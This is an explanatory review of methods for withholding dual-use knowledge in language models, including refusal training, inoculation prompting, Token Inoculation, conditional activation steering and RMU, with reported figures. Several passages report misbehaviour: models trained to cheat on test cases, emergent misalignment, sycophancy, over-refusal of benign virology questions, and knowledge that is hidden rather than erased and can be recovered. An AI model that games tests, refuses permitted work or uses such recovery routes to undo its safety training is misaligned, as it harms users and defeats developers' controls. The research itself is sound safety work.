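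Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured this kind of spillover in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Refusal training on hazardous biology cut its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 1.9%, but also cut its average on a selection of MMLU subjects from 79.7% to 47.9%. One of the refusal-trained models refused 97 of the 166 questions in MMLU's virology test, all of which they treat as benign.

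Refusal training also leaves the underlying ability in place. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) builds on earlier evidence that training a model to avoid toxic language only bypasses the mechanism that produces it, and that later fine-tuning can bring the toxic language back, even by accident.

### Control tokens

Conditional training gives the model an explicit signal instead of leaving it to find one in the question. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split their training text into sentences or lines and scored each one, for example for toxicity. They put a special "good" token before each segment that scored well enough and a "bad" token before the rest. The model trained on all of this text in the usual way, so it learned both p(x | good) and p(x | bad), the distributions of text x that follows each token.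 To get acceptable text, the developer begins the prompt with the "good" token.

Conditional training puts a different label on text that scores badly, rather than deleting it as a data filter would, so the model can still learn vocabulary and facts from it.

The labels had drawbacks. Korbak and colleagues suspected that ordinary unlabelled text was unfamiliar to a model trained only on labelled text, and that leaving some sentences unlabelled would help. When they introduced the labels to a model that had already finished pretraining, its behavior and abilities both dipped noticeably over the next 100 million tokens of training.

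Li, Chen and colleagues later tried two similar schemes on a 1-billion-parameter model. One labels each training text with a toxicity score, and the other with a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. When prompted for non-toxic text, the labelled models scored 22.0 and 19.0 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, compared with 41.4 for a model trained on clean text without labels. On a second test they scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly better than the unlabelled model's 31.2. The labels' effectiveness appears to depend a good deal on the prompts.

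### Inoculation prompting

Control tokens require someone to score every segment of the training text, but inoculation prompting needs only a description of the unwanted behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently and described it in October 2025, in papers that were both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the behavior less than it would have after training on the same examples without the instruction.

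Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers picked up both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the resulting model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When they instead included an instruction to use capitals, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

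The proposed explanation is that the instruction leaves less to learn. For the token v that actually comes next, a training step pushes up the score z(v) in proportion to 1 − p(v), where p(v) is the probability the model already gives v. If the instruction already makes Spanish words likely, p(v) is close to 1 for those words, and training hardly changes the weights to favour Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so training has to change the weights to favour writing in capitals.

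The method is most useful against side effects of fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that, on three datasets that cause it, a single instruction describing the model as malicious removed most of the wider misbehavior, although the models still learned the narrow behavior. On the insecure-code dataset, a more specific instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the error did not.

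Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programs that all cheated by working only for the test case shown. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. The instructions that drew out the most unwanted behavior before training generally worked best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a test on flattery, replacing "behave" with "respond" made one instruction much less effective.

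This work all concerns habits rather than facts, and the model still has the habits. Tan and colleagues could bring them out fairly easily with other instructions, which they name as a difference between inoculation and unlearning. In their original title, they claimed that the method can suppress traits, but in the title of the 2026 ICLR conference version, *Inoculation Prompting*, they claim only that it can reduce them. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that a model inoculated against agreeing with false claims rarely corrects them.

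### Does the meaning of the instruction matter?

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the effect of inoculation prompting has a simpler cause. If every training example contains the same sentence, a model may learn to behave in the trained way only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence then weakens everything the model learned from those examples, whatever the sentence meant.

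Riché and Warncke tested this in seven settings, most of them from the two original papers. In several, a fixed sentence unrelated to the task, such as a fact about a planet, also reduced some of the trained behavior. Real inoculation instructions often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. When they replaced the single instruction with thousands of rewordings, the wanted trait usually came back, but in most settings more of the unwanted trait did too.

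Riché and Warncke's results varied by setting. Unrelated sentences did not suppress either trait in the Spanish and capitals setting, and the programming results were inconclusive. Most of their data points come from single training runs. They think that genuine inoculation causes most of the effect when the method succeeds, but they cannot say how much. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports this view. Across three models of 6.9 billion parameters, a strong instruction lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2 or 0.3%, and instructions that described the trait worked better than placebo instructions.

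If a model has tied a behavior to a pattern in the prompt, a similar pattern may bring the behavior back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a special instruction, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. However, some harmless-looking instructions raised the inoculated models' rate considerably. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similar activations predict when a prompt will bring the behavior back better than similar wording does. Its evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in one family of models.

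Using a new token that appears in no ordinary prompt might avoid accidental matches, but the token has no meaning at first, so it cannot make the unwanted behavior less surprising. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) therefore taught a 120-billion-parameter model what the new token meant. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a context named by the new token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the new token present.

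Without the token, the model gave risky advice on 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the preparatory documents. Harmless features of the training answers, such as being in German, carried over as intended. But the rate of risky advice rose to between 38% and 51% when prompts contained ordinary words related to the token's meaning. Standard inoculation prompting led to risky advice less often than this method did. The method also did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model.

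### Token Inoculation

Lee, Han and Yun apply a similar idea to dual-use knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains the model to give the hazardous answer when a special mark is present and to refuse the same question when the mark is absent.

To decide which sentences to mark, Lee, Han and Yun used keyword lists to pick 1,000 sentences about laboratory manipulation and 1,000 about clinical medicine from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology texts. They turned each sentence into a vector with a standard text encoder. If c₁ and c₂ are the average vectors of the laboratory and clinical sentences, the direction h = (c₁ − c₂)/‖c₁ − c₂‖ runs from clinical medicine towards laboratory manipulation. A sentence's hazard score is the cosine of the angle between its vector s and h. They placed the mark before every sentence that scored above a threshold, then continued pretraining an existing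 chat model on 5,000 of the biology texts and 10,000 general texts from Wikipedia.

Fine-tuning then uses 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions, each followed by the mark and then the answer, and 500 of the same questions followed by a refusal, without the mark. For a question q with answer a, refusal r and mark m, training lowers both −log p(a | q, m) and −log p(r | q). About 7,000 everyday conversations and simple science questions help preserve normal behavior. Neither stage trains the model to write the mark, and the provider leaves it out when serving the public.

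The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three runs. The MMLU column is a weighted average of biology, virology and subjects outside science and engineering, not of all 57 subjects.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU average (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 44.9 | 0.54 |
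| NPO | 44.8 | 50.3 | 0.51 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 0.42 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of safety and utility. Safety is the share of its original accuracy on hazardous questions that the model loses, which for Token Inoculation is 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77. Utility is the share of its original accuracy on MMLU's virology test that it keeps, which is 48.2/53.6 = 0.90. The combined score is therefore 2 × 0.77 × 0.90 / (0.77 + 0.90) = 0.83. Plain refusal training has the highest safety but still scores badly, because a harmonic mean is high only when both numbers are high.

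RMU does nearly as well as Token Inoculation in the first two columns. Its safety is 1 − 22.9/79.2 = 0.71, so its combined score of 0.69 implies a utility of about 0.67. The model trained with RMU kept most of its general knowledge but lost about a third of its accuracy on virology, the subject closest to the hazard.

However, the score favours refusal over ignorance. A model that knew nothing hazardous would still guess a quarter of the multiple-choice answers correctly, which limits its safety to 1 − 25/79.2 = 0.68. Even if it lost nothing on virology, its combined score would be 0.81, slightly below Token Inoculation's. Such multiple-choice results therefore can't show that marking is better than perfect removal.

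Token Inoculation had the highest combined score on all five models tested, but its absolute results varied. On Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 30.2%, and the MMLU average dropped from 71.9% to 56.2%. On Microsoft's Phi-4-14B, Token Inoculation scored 0.79 and plain refusal training scored 0.76, a gap much smaller than the variation between the refusal runs. Plain refusal training generally gave inconsistent scores, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across three runs on Qwen2.5-14B.

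Both stages of training contributed. Without marks in the continued pretraining, the fine-tuned Qwen model still answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions. Marking 40.5% of the sentences worked best in the multiple-choice tests. Marking fewer left the model more accurate on hazardous questions, and marking more made it less accurate on virology. The method also did better than the alternatives in cybersecurity, but Lee, Han and Yun had to add benign security material. This material is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse it.

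### When the model has to write the answer

Unlike a wrong choice on a multiple-choice test, a wrong written answer may still contain something useful to an attacker. Lee, Han and Yun therefore removed the answer options and had the models write their answers, running each method once. Another language model graded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and three models judged whether it contained details someone could use to cause harm.

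The model with Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and answered 5.3% correctly, down from 42.7% for the original model. RMU almost never refused. It answered 8.4% correctly and most of the rest wrongly. At least one judge found usable detail in 13.8% of RMU's answers, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered most dangerous, the rate was 38.7% for RMU and 8.5% for Token Inoculation. Plain refusal training had lower rates than both, at 3.5% overall and 2.8% on those 142 questions.

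The model trained with Token Inoculation refused 30.1% of the benign virology questions, and the model given plain refusal training refused 48.2%. The original model refused none. The utility score understates the effect on honest users because it counts only correct answers, and the original model got just 34.3% of these questions right. The Token Inoculation model got 29.5% right, which gives it a utility of 0.86 even though it refused nearly a third of the questions.

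A separate multiple-choice test in the usual chat format showed a similar effect in general biology. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, and the model refused a fifth of the questions.

### Who supplies the mark

In the same chat test, the Qwen model still answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly when the provider supplied the mark, slightly more than the original model. Without the mark, it answered 10.1% correctly. Typing the mark into a request did not help users, and the refusal rate on hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%.

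Lee, Han and Yun assume that the weights are closed and that the provider controls the software that adds the mark. They accept that an open-weight release would also need other defences. Their tests of the mark itself are reassuring, but O'Brien and colleagues found a leak in their own model with a different test, which used related words. Token Inoculation may be less prone to that problem because it trains the model to refuse the unmarked question explicitly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues did not train their model to refuse the same questions without the token.

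The mark does not help the model distinguish a chemistry teacher from a person with bad intent when both type the same words. A provider must identify trusted users some other way, but it could then supply the mark for them and serve everyone from one set of weights, instead of keeping an unlearned model alongside an unrestricted one.

### Naming in the prompt what to forget

A marker can also work the other way round, so that the model answers by default and withholds only what the prompt specifies. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) calls this in-context knowledge unlearning. Its example is a company whose model should discuss internal projects with employees but not with outside consultants. The operator puts the information to be withheld between two special tokens in the prompt, and can change that information with each request.

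Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned models on two kinds of example. If the marked word is "Paris" and the question is where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model should reply "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan", it should answer the same question normally. The loss is the sum of −log p("forgot" | u, q) over the first kind and −log p(r | u, q) over the second, where u is the marked information, q is the question and r is the normal answer.

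After training on questions about authors, Llama 2-7B correctly replied "forgot" to 85.0% of new questions about authors where it should have, and correctly answered 80.0% of those where the marked word was irrelevant. On general questions about the world, it correctly replied "forgot" to 92.3% but correctly answered only 42.7% of those where the marked word was irrelevant. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern on the general questions, with 46.2% correct "forgot" replies and 74.4% correct answers. When Takashiro and colleagues used the same fine-tuning method with a dataset about famous people's lives, the rate of correct "forgot" replies outside that subject fell to between 14.5% and 32.5%. The models had learned the rule, but how well they applied it to new material depended heavily on the training examples.

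Takashiro and colleagues then examined the models' layers with the logit lens. A language model computes its activations in a series of layers and normally uses only the last layer to score possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that scoring step to earlier layers, to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. For the Eiffel Tower question, "Paris" appeared in the intermediate layers even when the prompt had marked it, and "forgot" replaced it only in the last layer. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

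We can safely conclude that the knowledge remains, since the same model gives the answer when the prompt doesn't mark it. The evidence about which layers determine whether the knowledge is used is weaker. Takashiro and colleagues also measured how consistently the right answer ranked first across the layers, and on new questions about authors the score was close to zero for every fine-tuning method. It was also zero or close to zero for models in which they had trained only the last layer. The earlier layers of those models kept their original weights, so a low score cannot mean that those layers had lost the knowledge. The logit lens can detect an answer that a layer is close to producing, but it can miss knowledge stored in another form.

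### Does a model need to know a hazard to refuse it precisely?

Lee, Han and Yun think that keeping hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse the right questions. They suggest that a model that can predict the hazardous answer can base its refusal on that answer, while a model that cannot must rely on the question's vocabulary. If they are right, removing the knowledge makes a model worse at distinguishing a teacher's questions from dangerous ones, and a developer has to choose between removing the knowledge and refusing accurately.

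They tested the idea by varying the share of hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data that were correct. They used five levels between 30% and 100%, with five runs at each, and kept everything else the same. They measured refusal selectivity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate on benign questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones. It is 1 when a model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 when it refuses both equally often. On the written answers described above, it would be 1 − 30.1/87.9 = 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training.

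The runs that could still answer more of the hazardous questions with the mark present also tended to be more selective without it. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 24 runs, where 1 would mean that both measures put the runs in the same order. Lee, Han and Yun excluded one other run because its refusal rates fell outside set limits.

The experiment randomised the share of correct answers, but the 0.54 correlation is between two quantities measured after training, and some other difference between the runs could have raised both. A smaller experiment with answers of several sentences gives more direct evidence. In it, selectivity also rose with the share of correct answers that Lee, Han and Yun assigned, though the correlation of 0.52 across 15 runs was only just significant (p = 0.045).

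Every model in these experiments also started out knowing the material. Fine-tuning such a model on wrong answers makes it less accurate when the mark is present, but does not produce a model that never learned the subject. The model with plain refusal training started from the same checkpoint yet refused far more benign questions, so knowing the hazard was clearly not enough to prevent this. Practice in giving the answer in one context and refusing it in another seems to have helped.

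Li, Chen and colleagues suspected that when pretraining data contains little toxic text, a model's internal representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. A feature's entanglement measures this overlap. For feature i, it is the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j, where each feature's v is its direction in the model's activations, scaled to length 1. In a very small model with 12 features and 4 dimensions to represent them, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and it became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

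Li, Chen and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Simple classifiers identified toxic text slightly more accurately from the activations of models that had seen more of it. Without further treatment, a model whose training data was 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity, and the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4. But shifting the models' activations away from toxicity as they ran, a technique called activation steering, reversed the order. A weak shift brought the model with the 4chan text down to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean one, and the two were about equally good at predicting ordinary text.

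The same model also responded better to DPO, scoring 27.5 afterward, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Its advantage after ordinary supervised fine-tuning was under 2 points. The benefit of steering shrank once the share of toxic text passed 10%.

This experiment is good evidence that exposure can make toxicity easier to control in small models, but it is weak evidence about dual-use knowledge. Toxicity is a way of speaking that a developer may want to suppress in every context, and the experiment did not test whether a model could give a fact to one user and withhold it from another.

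There is also contrary evidence from models that had not seen the material. Rathi and Radford's models, trained without medical tokens, learned to refuse health questions without refusing ordinary ones notably more often. Kale and Harris found that a model trained only on their benign examples still separated harmful from benign uses well. Rathi and Radford's test was easy in this respect because the models had to refuse a whole subject. Kale and Harris's result is a more direct challenge because the harmful and benign uses involve the same concepts. However, on their measure, a model scores the same whether it is unable to help with a harmful request or recognises the request and declines it.

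A better test would give the same refusal training to models that differ only in whether they saw the hazardous material in pretraining. Lee, Han and Yun did not compare their models with one trained on filtered data. Their results give developers who have already decided to keep the knowledge a good reason to train answers and refusals together, but are not strong enough to justify keeping hazardous knowledge just to make refusals more precise.

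## Can steering withhold knowledge in some contexts and leave it in others?

Unlike refusal training and Token Inoculation, which change a model's weights, activation steering changes only the activations while the model runs, so an operator can apply it to one request and skip it for the next. It can withhold dual-use knowledge selectively only if hazardous requests produce a recognisable pattern in the activations.

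### Finding a direction and adding it

A model's activations for one token at one layer are a list of up to several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many traits of a text, such as flattery or refusal, correspond roughly to a direction in this space. To find the direction for refusal, researchers run the model on examples in which it refuses and examples in which it complies, then average each group's activations at one layer. In the version that *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes, the direction is the difference v = m₁ − m₂, where m₁ is the average for refusals and m₂ the average for compliance.

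When someone uses the model, software adds αv to the activations h at that layer, and the later layers compute the reply from the new values. The constant α sets the strength. Subtracting some of the flattery direction instead makes replies less flattering. If α is too small, little changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

### The cost of steering every request

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested always-on steering in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and looked for features that were active while the model refused a dangerous request. They held one of these features at a high value for every prompt. The table compares two steering settings with an unsteered model and with a written instruction to consider safety.

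| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Written instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |

The scores in the last two columns dropped because the steered model got more questions wrong. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found no refusals in the test answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other. Holding a feature for philosophy at a high value could do even more damage, so the problem isn't specific to safety.

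Their autoencoder was small, and a larger one might have had a more precise feature. Later work has found forms of steering with milder side effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 60% fewer dishonest answers on one test, with coherence and general ability preserved. But side effects on refusal are still common. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering for other purposes made models refuse more benign prompts and changed how well they resisted misuse. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a learned correction to the steering direction can remove much of the effect on misuse resistance with little loss of general ability.

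### Steering only when a condition holds

A more direct remedy is to leave harmless requests unsteered. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed a method called CAST that uses two directions. The behavior direction v pushes the model towards refusal, as before. The condition direction c represents a kind of request, and the software compares the current activations with it before doing anything:

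h′ = h + g(h) · α · v, where g(h) = 1 if s(h) > θ, and g(h) = 0 otherwise.

Here θ is a threshold, and s(h) is the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c. Since the projection lies along c, this equals |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖). For example, if c points along the first of two axes and h is (3, 4), s(h) is 3/5 = 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would switch the steering on. Lee, Padhi and colleagues also pass the projection through a function that limits large values. At some layers the harmful prompts have the lower similarity, so there the researchers switch steering on when s(h) is below the threshold. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, steering came on when s(h) at the seventh layer fell below 0.048. Once on, it stays on for the rest of the reply.

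To find c, they had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction. They pooled the activations for both groups and took the direction along which these varied most. They then searched for the layer, threshold and comparison (above or below the threshold) that gave the highest F1 on these examples. The method doesn't change the model's weights, and most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

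The method raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 new harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 new harmless ones. For a small Qwen model, the rates rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and from 0% to 2.2%. For comparison, two Llama models with ordinary safety training refused 76.2% and 88.4% of the harmful prompts. In all seven models tested, steering without the condition raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

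This is good evidence that a broad category such as "harmful request" has a usable signature inside a model. *Steering Externalities* (2026) likewise reports that a linear boundary accurately separates harmful from harmless prompts across layers, although steering for unrelated purposes can make that boundary less clear.

### How often the condition fires wrongly

Most real requests are harmless, so even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% can make most refusals mistaken. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the steered Qwen model would refuse about 24 harmless requests for every harmful one it refused. The harmless test prompts were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, because they were everyday instructions, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. Few would have come near a dangerous subject.

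The condition can also fail on harmless text that differs from the examples used to set it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) applied CAST's search to Llama 3.1 and found that the resulting threshold switched on steering for many benign mathematics questions. Another method, which compares each prompt with stored harmful and harmless prototypes, missed many harmful prompts written to evade detection. *ALTSTEER*'s own condition, based on how closely the activations match the refusal direction, was more consistent across subjects. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the collateral damage of such methods, still chooses CAST's condition by its F1 score on a validation set, so the result depends on how closely the validation prompts resemble users' prompts.

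Lee, Padhi and colleagues also tested narrower categories, which bear more directly on dual-use knowledge. They rewrote ordinary prompts to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or crime planning, and built a condition for each. An operator could combine conditions, for instance so that the model refused anything about law or health, or reverse one so that it answered on only one subject and refused the rest. The reversed rule worked better when the chosen subject was further in meaning from the others. For example, limiting a model to hate speech made it refuse other subjects more reliably than limiting it to legal opinions did. Hazardous chemistry and school chemistry are much closer in meaning than most of these categories are to each other.

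### Guardrails for a body of knowledge

CAST induces refusals. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used conditional steering to make a model behave as if it lacked certain knowledge. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, starts by running a sparse autoencoder on a forget set and a retain set. It selects features whose squared activations are much larger, on average, on the forget set. For each new input x, the software computes

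ρ(x) = (number of tokens on which any selected feature is active) / (number of tokens in x).

If ρ(x) is above a threshold, the software sets all the selected features to a large negative value on every token, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject. Otherwise it changes nothing. Muhamed and colleagues usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set, so by design about one harmless passage in twenty triggers the intervention. Raising the percentile lets through more of the hazardous questions, and lowering it below 90 does more damage to general knowledge.

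The guardrails were tested on Gemma-2-2B, with research papers as the forget set for biology and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The test used only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the four options, so its accuracy started at 100%. The guardrails reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to 29.6%, close to chance. RMU reduced it to 50.0%, and an earlier autoencoder method that suppressed its features without first judging the whole input reduced it to 59.2%. All three kept at least 99% of the original accuracy on the MMLU questions chosen for the test.

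Those MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but none came from the biology subjects. Human ageing, probably the closest to biology, was the only subject in which the guardrails lowered accuracy. For the cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology, so the closest benign subject was again missing. In another experiment, they chose features only by searching the feature descriptions for "Biology", and the guardrails still did better than RMU. A condition that recognised biology in general could therefore do well on this test, even if it also withheld answers from biology students.

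One experiment tested steering on related texts, with the Harry Potter books as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain set. Steering lowered the model's score for knowledge of the forget set from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the retain set rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU left the forget-set score almost unchanged at 32.6. So a condition can separate closely related texts, at least when the model has recently been fine-tuned on them. But these sets differ in source and wording, whereas a teacher's question and a dangerous one may differ only in purpose.

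### When the same question has two purposes

Like the mark in Token Inoculation, a condition on activations can't distinguish a teacher from a person with bad intent who types the same words. A model with fixed weights produces the same activations for the same text, apart from small numerical differences, so steering will turn on for both or neither.

A note in the prompt saying that an account belongs to a school would change the activations, but a user could write a similar claim. An operator that already knows who the user is can switch off the steering for that account without checking the activations.

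Even when benign and hazardous questions are worded differently, their representations inside a model may overlap, as Lee, Han and Yun found in the models they examined. Any threshold will then let some hazardous questions through, refuse some benign ones, or do both. Steering can recognise a subject and some ways of framing it, but these are only part of a context of use.

### Who controls the running system

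Run-time steering is done by software that changes the model's activations between two layers, and it is not stored in the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that software and get the answers the model gave before steering was added. With closed weights, users can't remove the steering, so the protection depends on how well the condition that triggers it works.

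Muhamed and colleagues tested resistance to retraining only for a provider that sells access to a model but keeps control of it and the autoencoder. Directions tend to survive further training, which helps such a provider. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found that an honesty direction taken from a trusted version of a model still worked on later fine-tuned versions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in pretraining mostly still worked on the finished chat model, although those for "evil" had a weaker effect in one model.

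A developer has to put the suppression into the weights to protect a model that leaves the developer's control. *CRISP* (2025) does this by selecting autoencoder features that are more active on unwanted text and training the model to suppress them there. Retraining could still undo the suppression.

### Persona vectors and steering during training

Steering can also influence what a model learns. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It generates replies with and without the trait and takes the difference between their average activations. An operator can then watch for the trait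 while the model runs, or subtract the vector to suppress it.

In preventative steering, developers add a vector for the unwanted behavior during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. This resembles inoculation prompting, but uses a vector instead of an instruction.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether the method affects anything else. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on answers that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, while steering them with vectors of increasing strength. Within each series, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points. But steering against hallucination greatly changed how the models responded to harmful requests. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Hallucination scores fell much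 less and stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

The change happened to improve safety, perhaps because the hallucination training had weakened refusals and the steering partly prevented this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which were positive on some safety benchmarks and negative on others. Each result comes from a single run. Persona vectors concern habits rather than facts, but the experiment is a warning for anyone who steers to withhold knowledge, because the model's other behavior changed while its MMLU score stayed stable.

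### RMU as steering written into the weights

RMU, which trains a model to produce meaningless activations on hazardous text and normal ones elsewhere, is usually classed as unlearning, but *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as steering the model's internal states. Much like CAST, RMU adds a vector when the input belongs to a certain category and otherwise leaves the activations more or less alone. In CAST, the vector points towards refusal and separate software checks the condition, while in RMU the vector points in a random direction and the model's own weights both check the condition and add the vector.

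In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) examined a 7-billion-parameter model after RMU. On hazardous prompts, its activations suddenly became much larger at the layer RMU had targeted, and the model wrote gibberish. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that RMU works well when the random vector is larger than the activations it displaces. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that if every hazardous prompt leads to the same vector, the later layers must treat all such questions alike. Those layers may still contain what they would need to answer.

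Much of the knowledge was still there. When Arditi and Chughtai cancelled the disturbance, the model regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. They suspect the rest did not return because RMU had repurposed some components the model once used for these subjects, but their attempts to confirm this were inconclusive. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model. This objection is weaker here than against retraining tests, because cancelling a disturbance teaches the model few, if any, facts.

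RMU's built-in condition also triggers on some ordinary questions. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget set. The correct answer was unchanged, yet accuracy fell by 19.0% for the RMU model compared with the original. Across six methods that penalise unwanted answers, including versions of NPO, it fell by an average of 43.3%. Dang and colleagues conclude that the forget set's vocabulary acts as a trigger and that the methods hide knowledge rather than erase it. Adding random noise to the activations for retained text during training recovered about a third of the accuracy RMU lost.

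On this evidence, most of what RMU does to biology knowledge is closer to conditional suppression than to removal. The condition is the presence of certain subject matter. Unlike CAST, RMU stays in effect when someone downloads the model, but an operator can't simply switch it off for a trusted user.

Some newer methods try to change the representations more deeply. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model against a small classifier that uses the model's activations to tell toxic text from harmless text. The model learns to make the activations for the two indistinguishable while keeping its predictions on harmless text. In GPT-2 Small, this lowered the toxicity score to 0.096, compared with 0.153 for RMU, and it held up better against attempts to bring the toxicity back. The experiments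 covered toxic language in small models, so they don't show that the method would work for chemistry. If it did, it would also erase the difference in activations that conditional steering needs to recognise a hazardous request.

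## How hard is it to bring the withheld knowledge back?

Activation steering leaves all of a model's knowledge in its weights, and RMU leaves much of it there. A developer may find this acceptable if the knowledge is hard to recover. The difficulty depends on whether a person can only send the model questions, has a copy of the weights, or has both the weights and good text on the missing subject.

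### What a relearning test measures

A relearning test retrains a model to measure how much training it takes to bring the withheld knowledge back. The test needs a baseline, since any model can learn a subject from scratch. The obvious baseline is a model that never had the knowledge, but for a large model that means paying for a second pretraining run on filtered data.

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing only facts that they left out of the retraining data. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the dates of 785 historical events. A tester retrains the model on 628 of them and asks four-option multiple-choice questions about the other 157. Guessing would get about 25% right, and learning the date of one event helps little with the date of an unrelated one. So if the model gets 70% of the held-out questions right, most of those dates were still in the weights after unlearning.

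Retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned also brings back others. This is probably because unlearning tends to make one general change to the model, such as scrambling its activations whenever a certain kind of question comes up, instead of a separate change for each fact. Retraining on some of the facts reverses that general change.

The argument fails if the model can work out the held-out facts from the rest. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up names and gave each one a random birth year. They took a model that had never seen any of these birth years, trained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. The best score they got was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

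### Eighty-eight per cent

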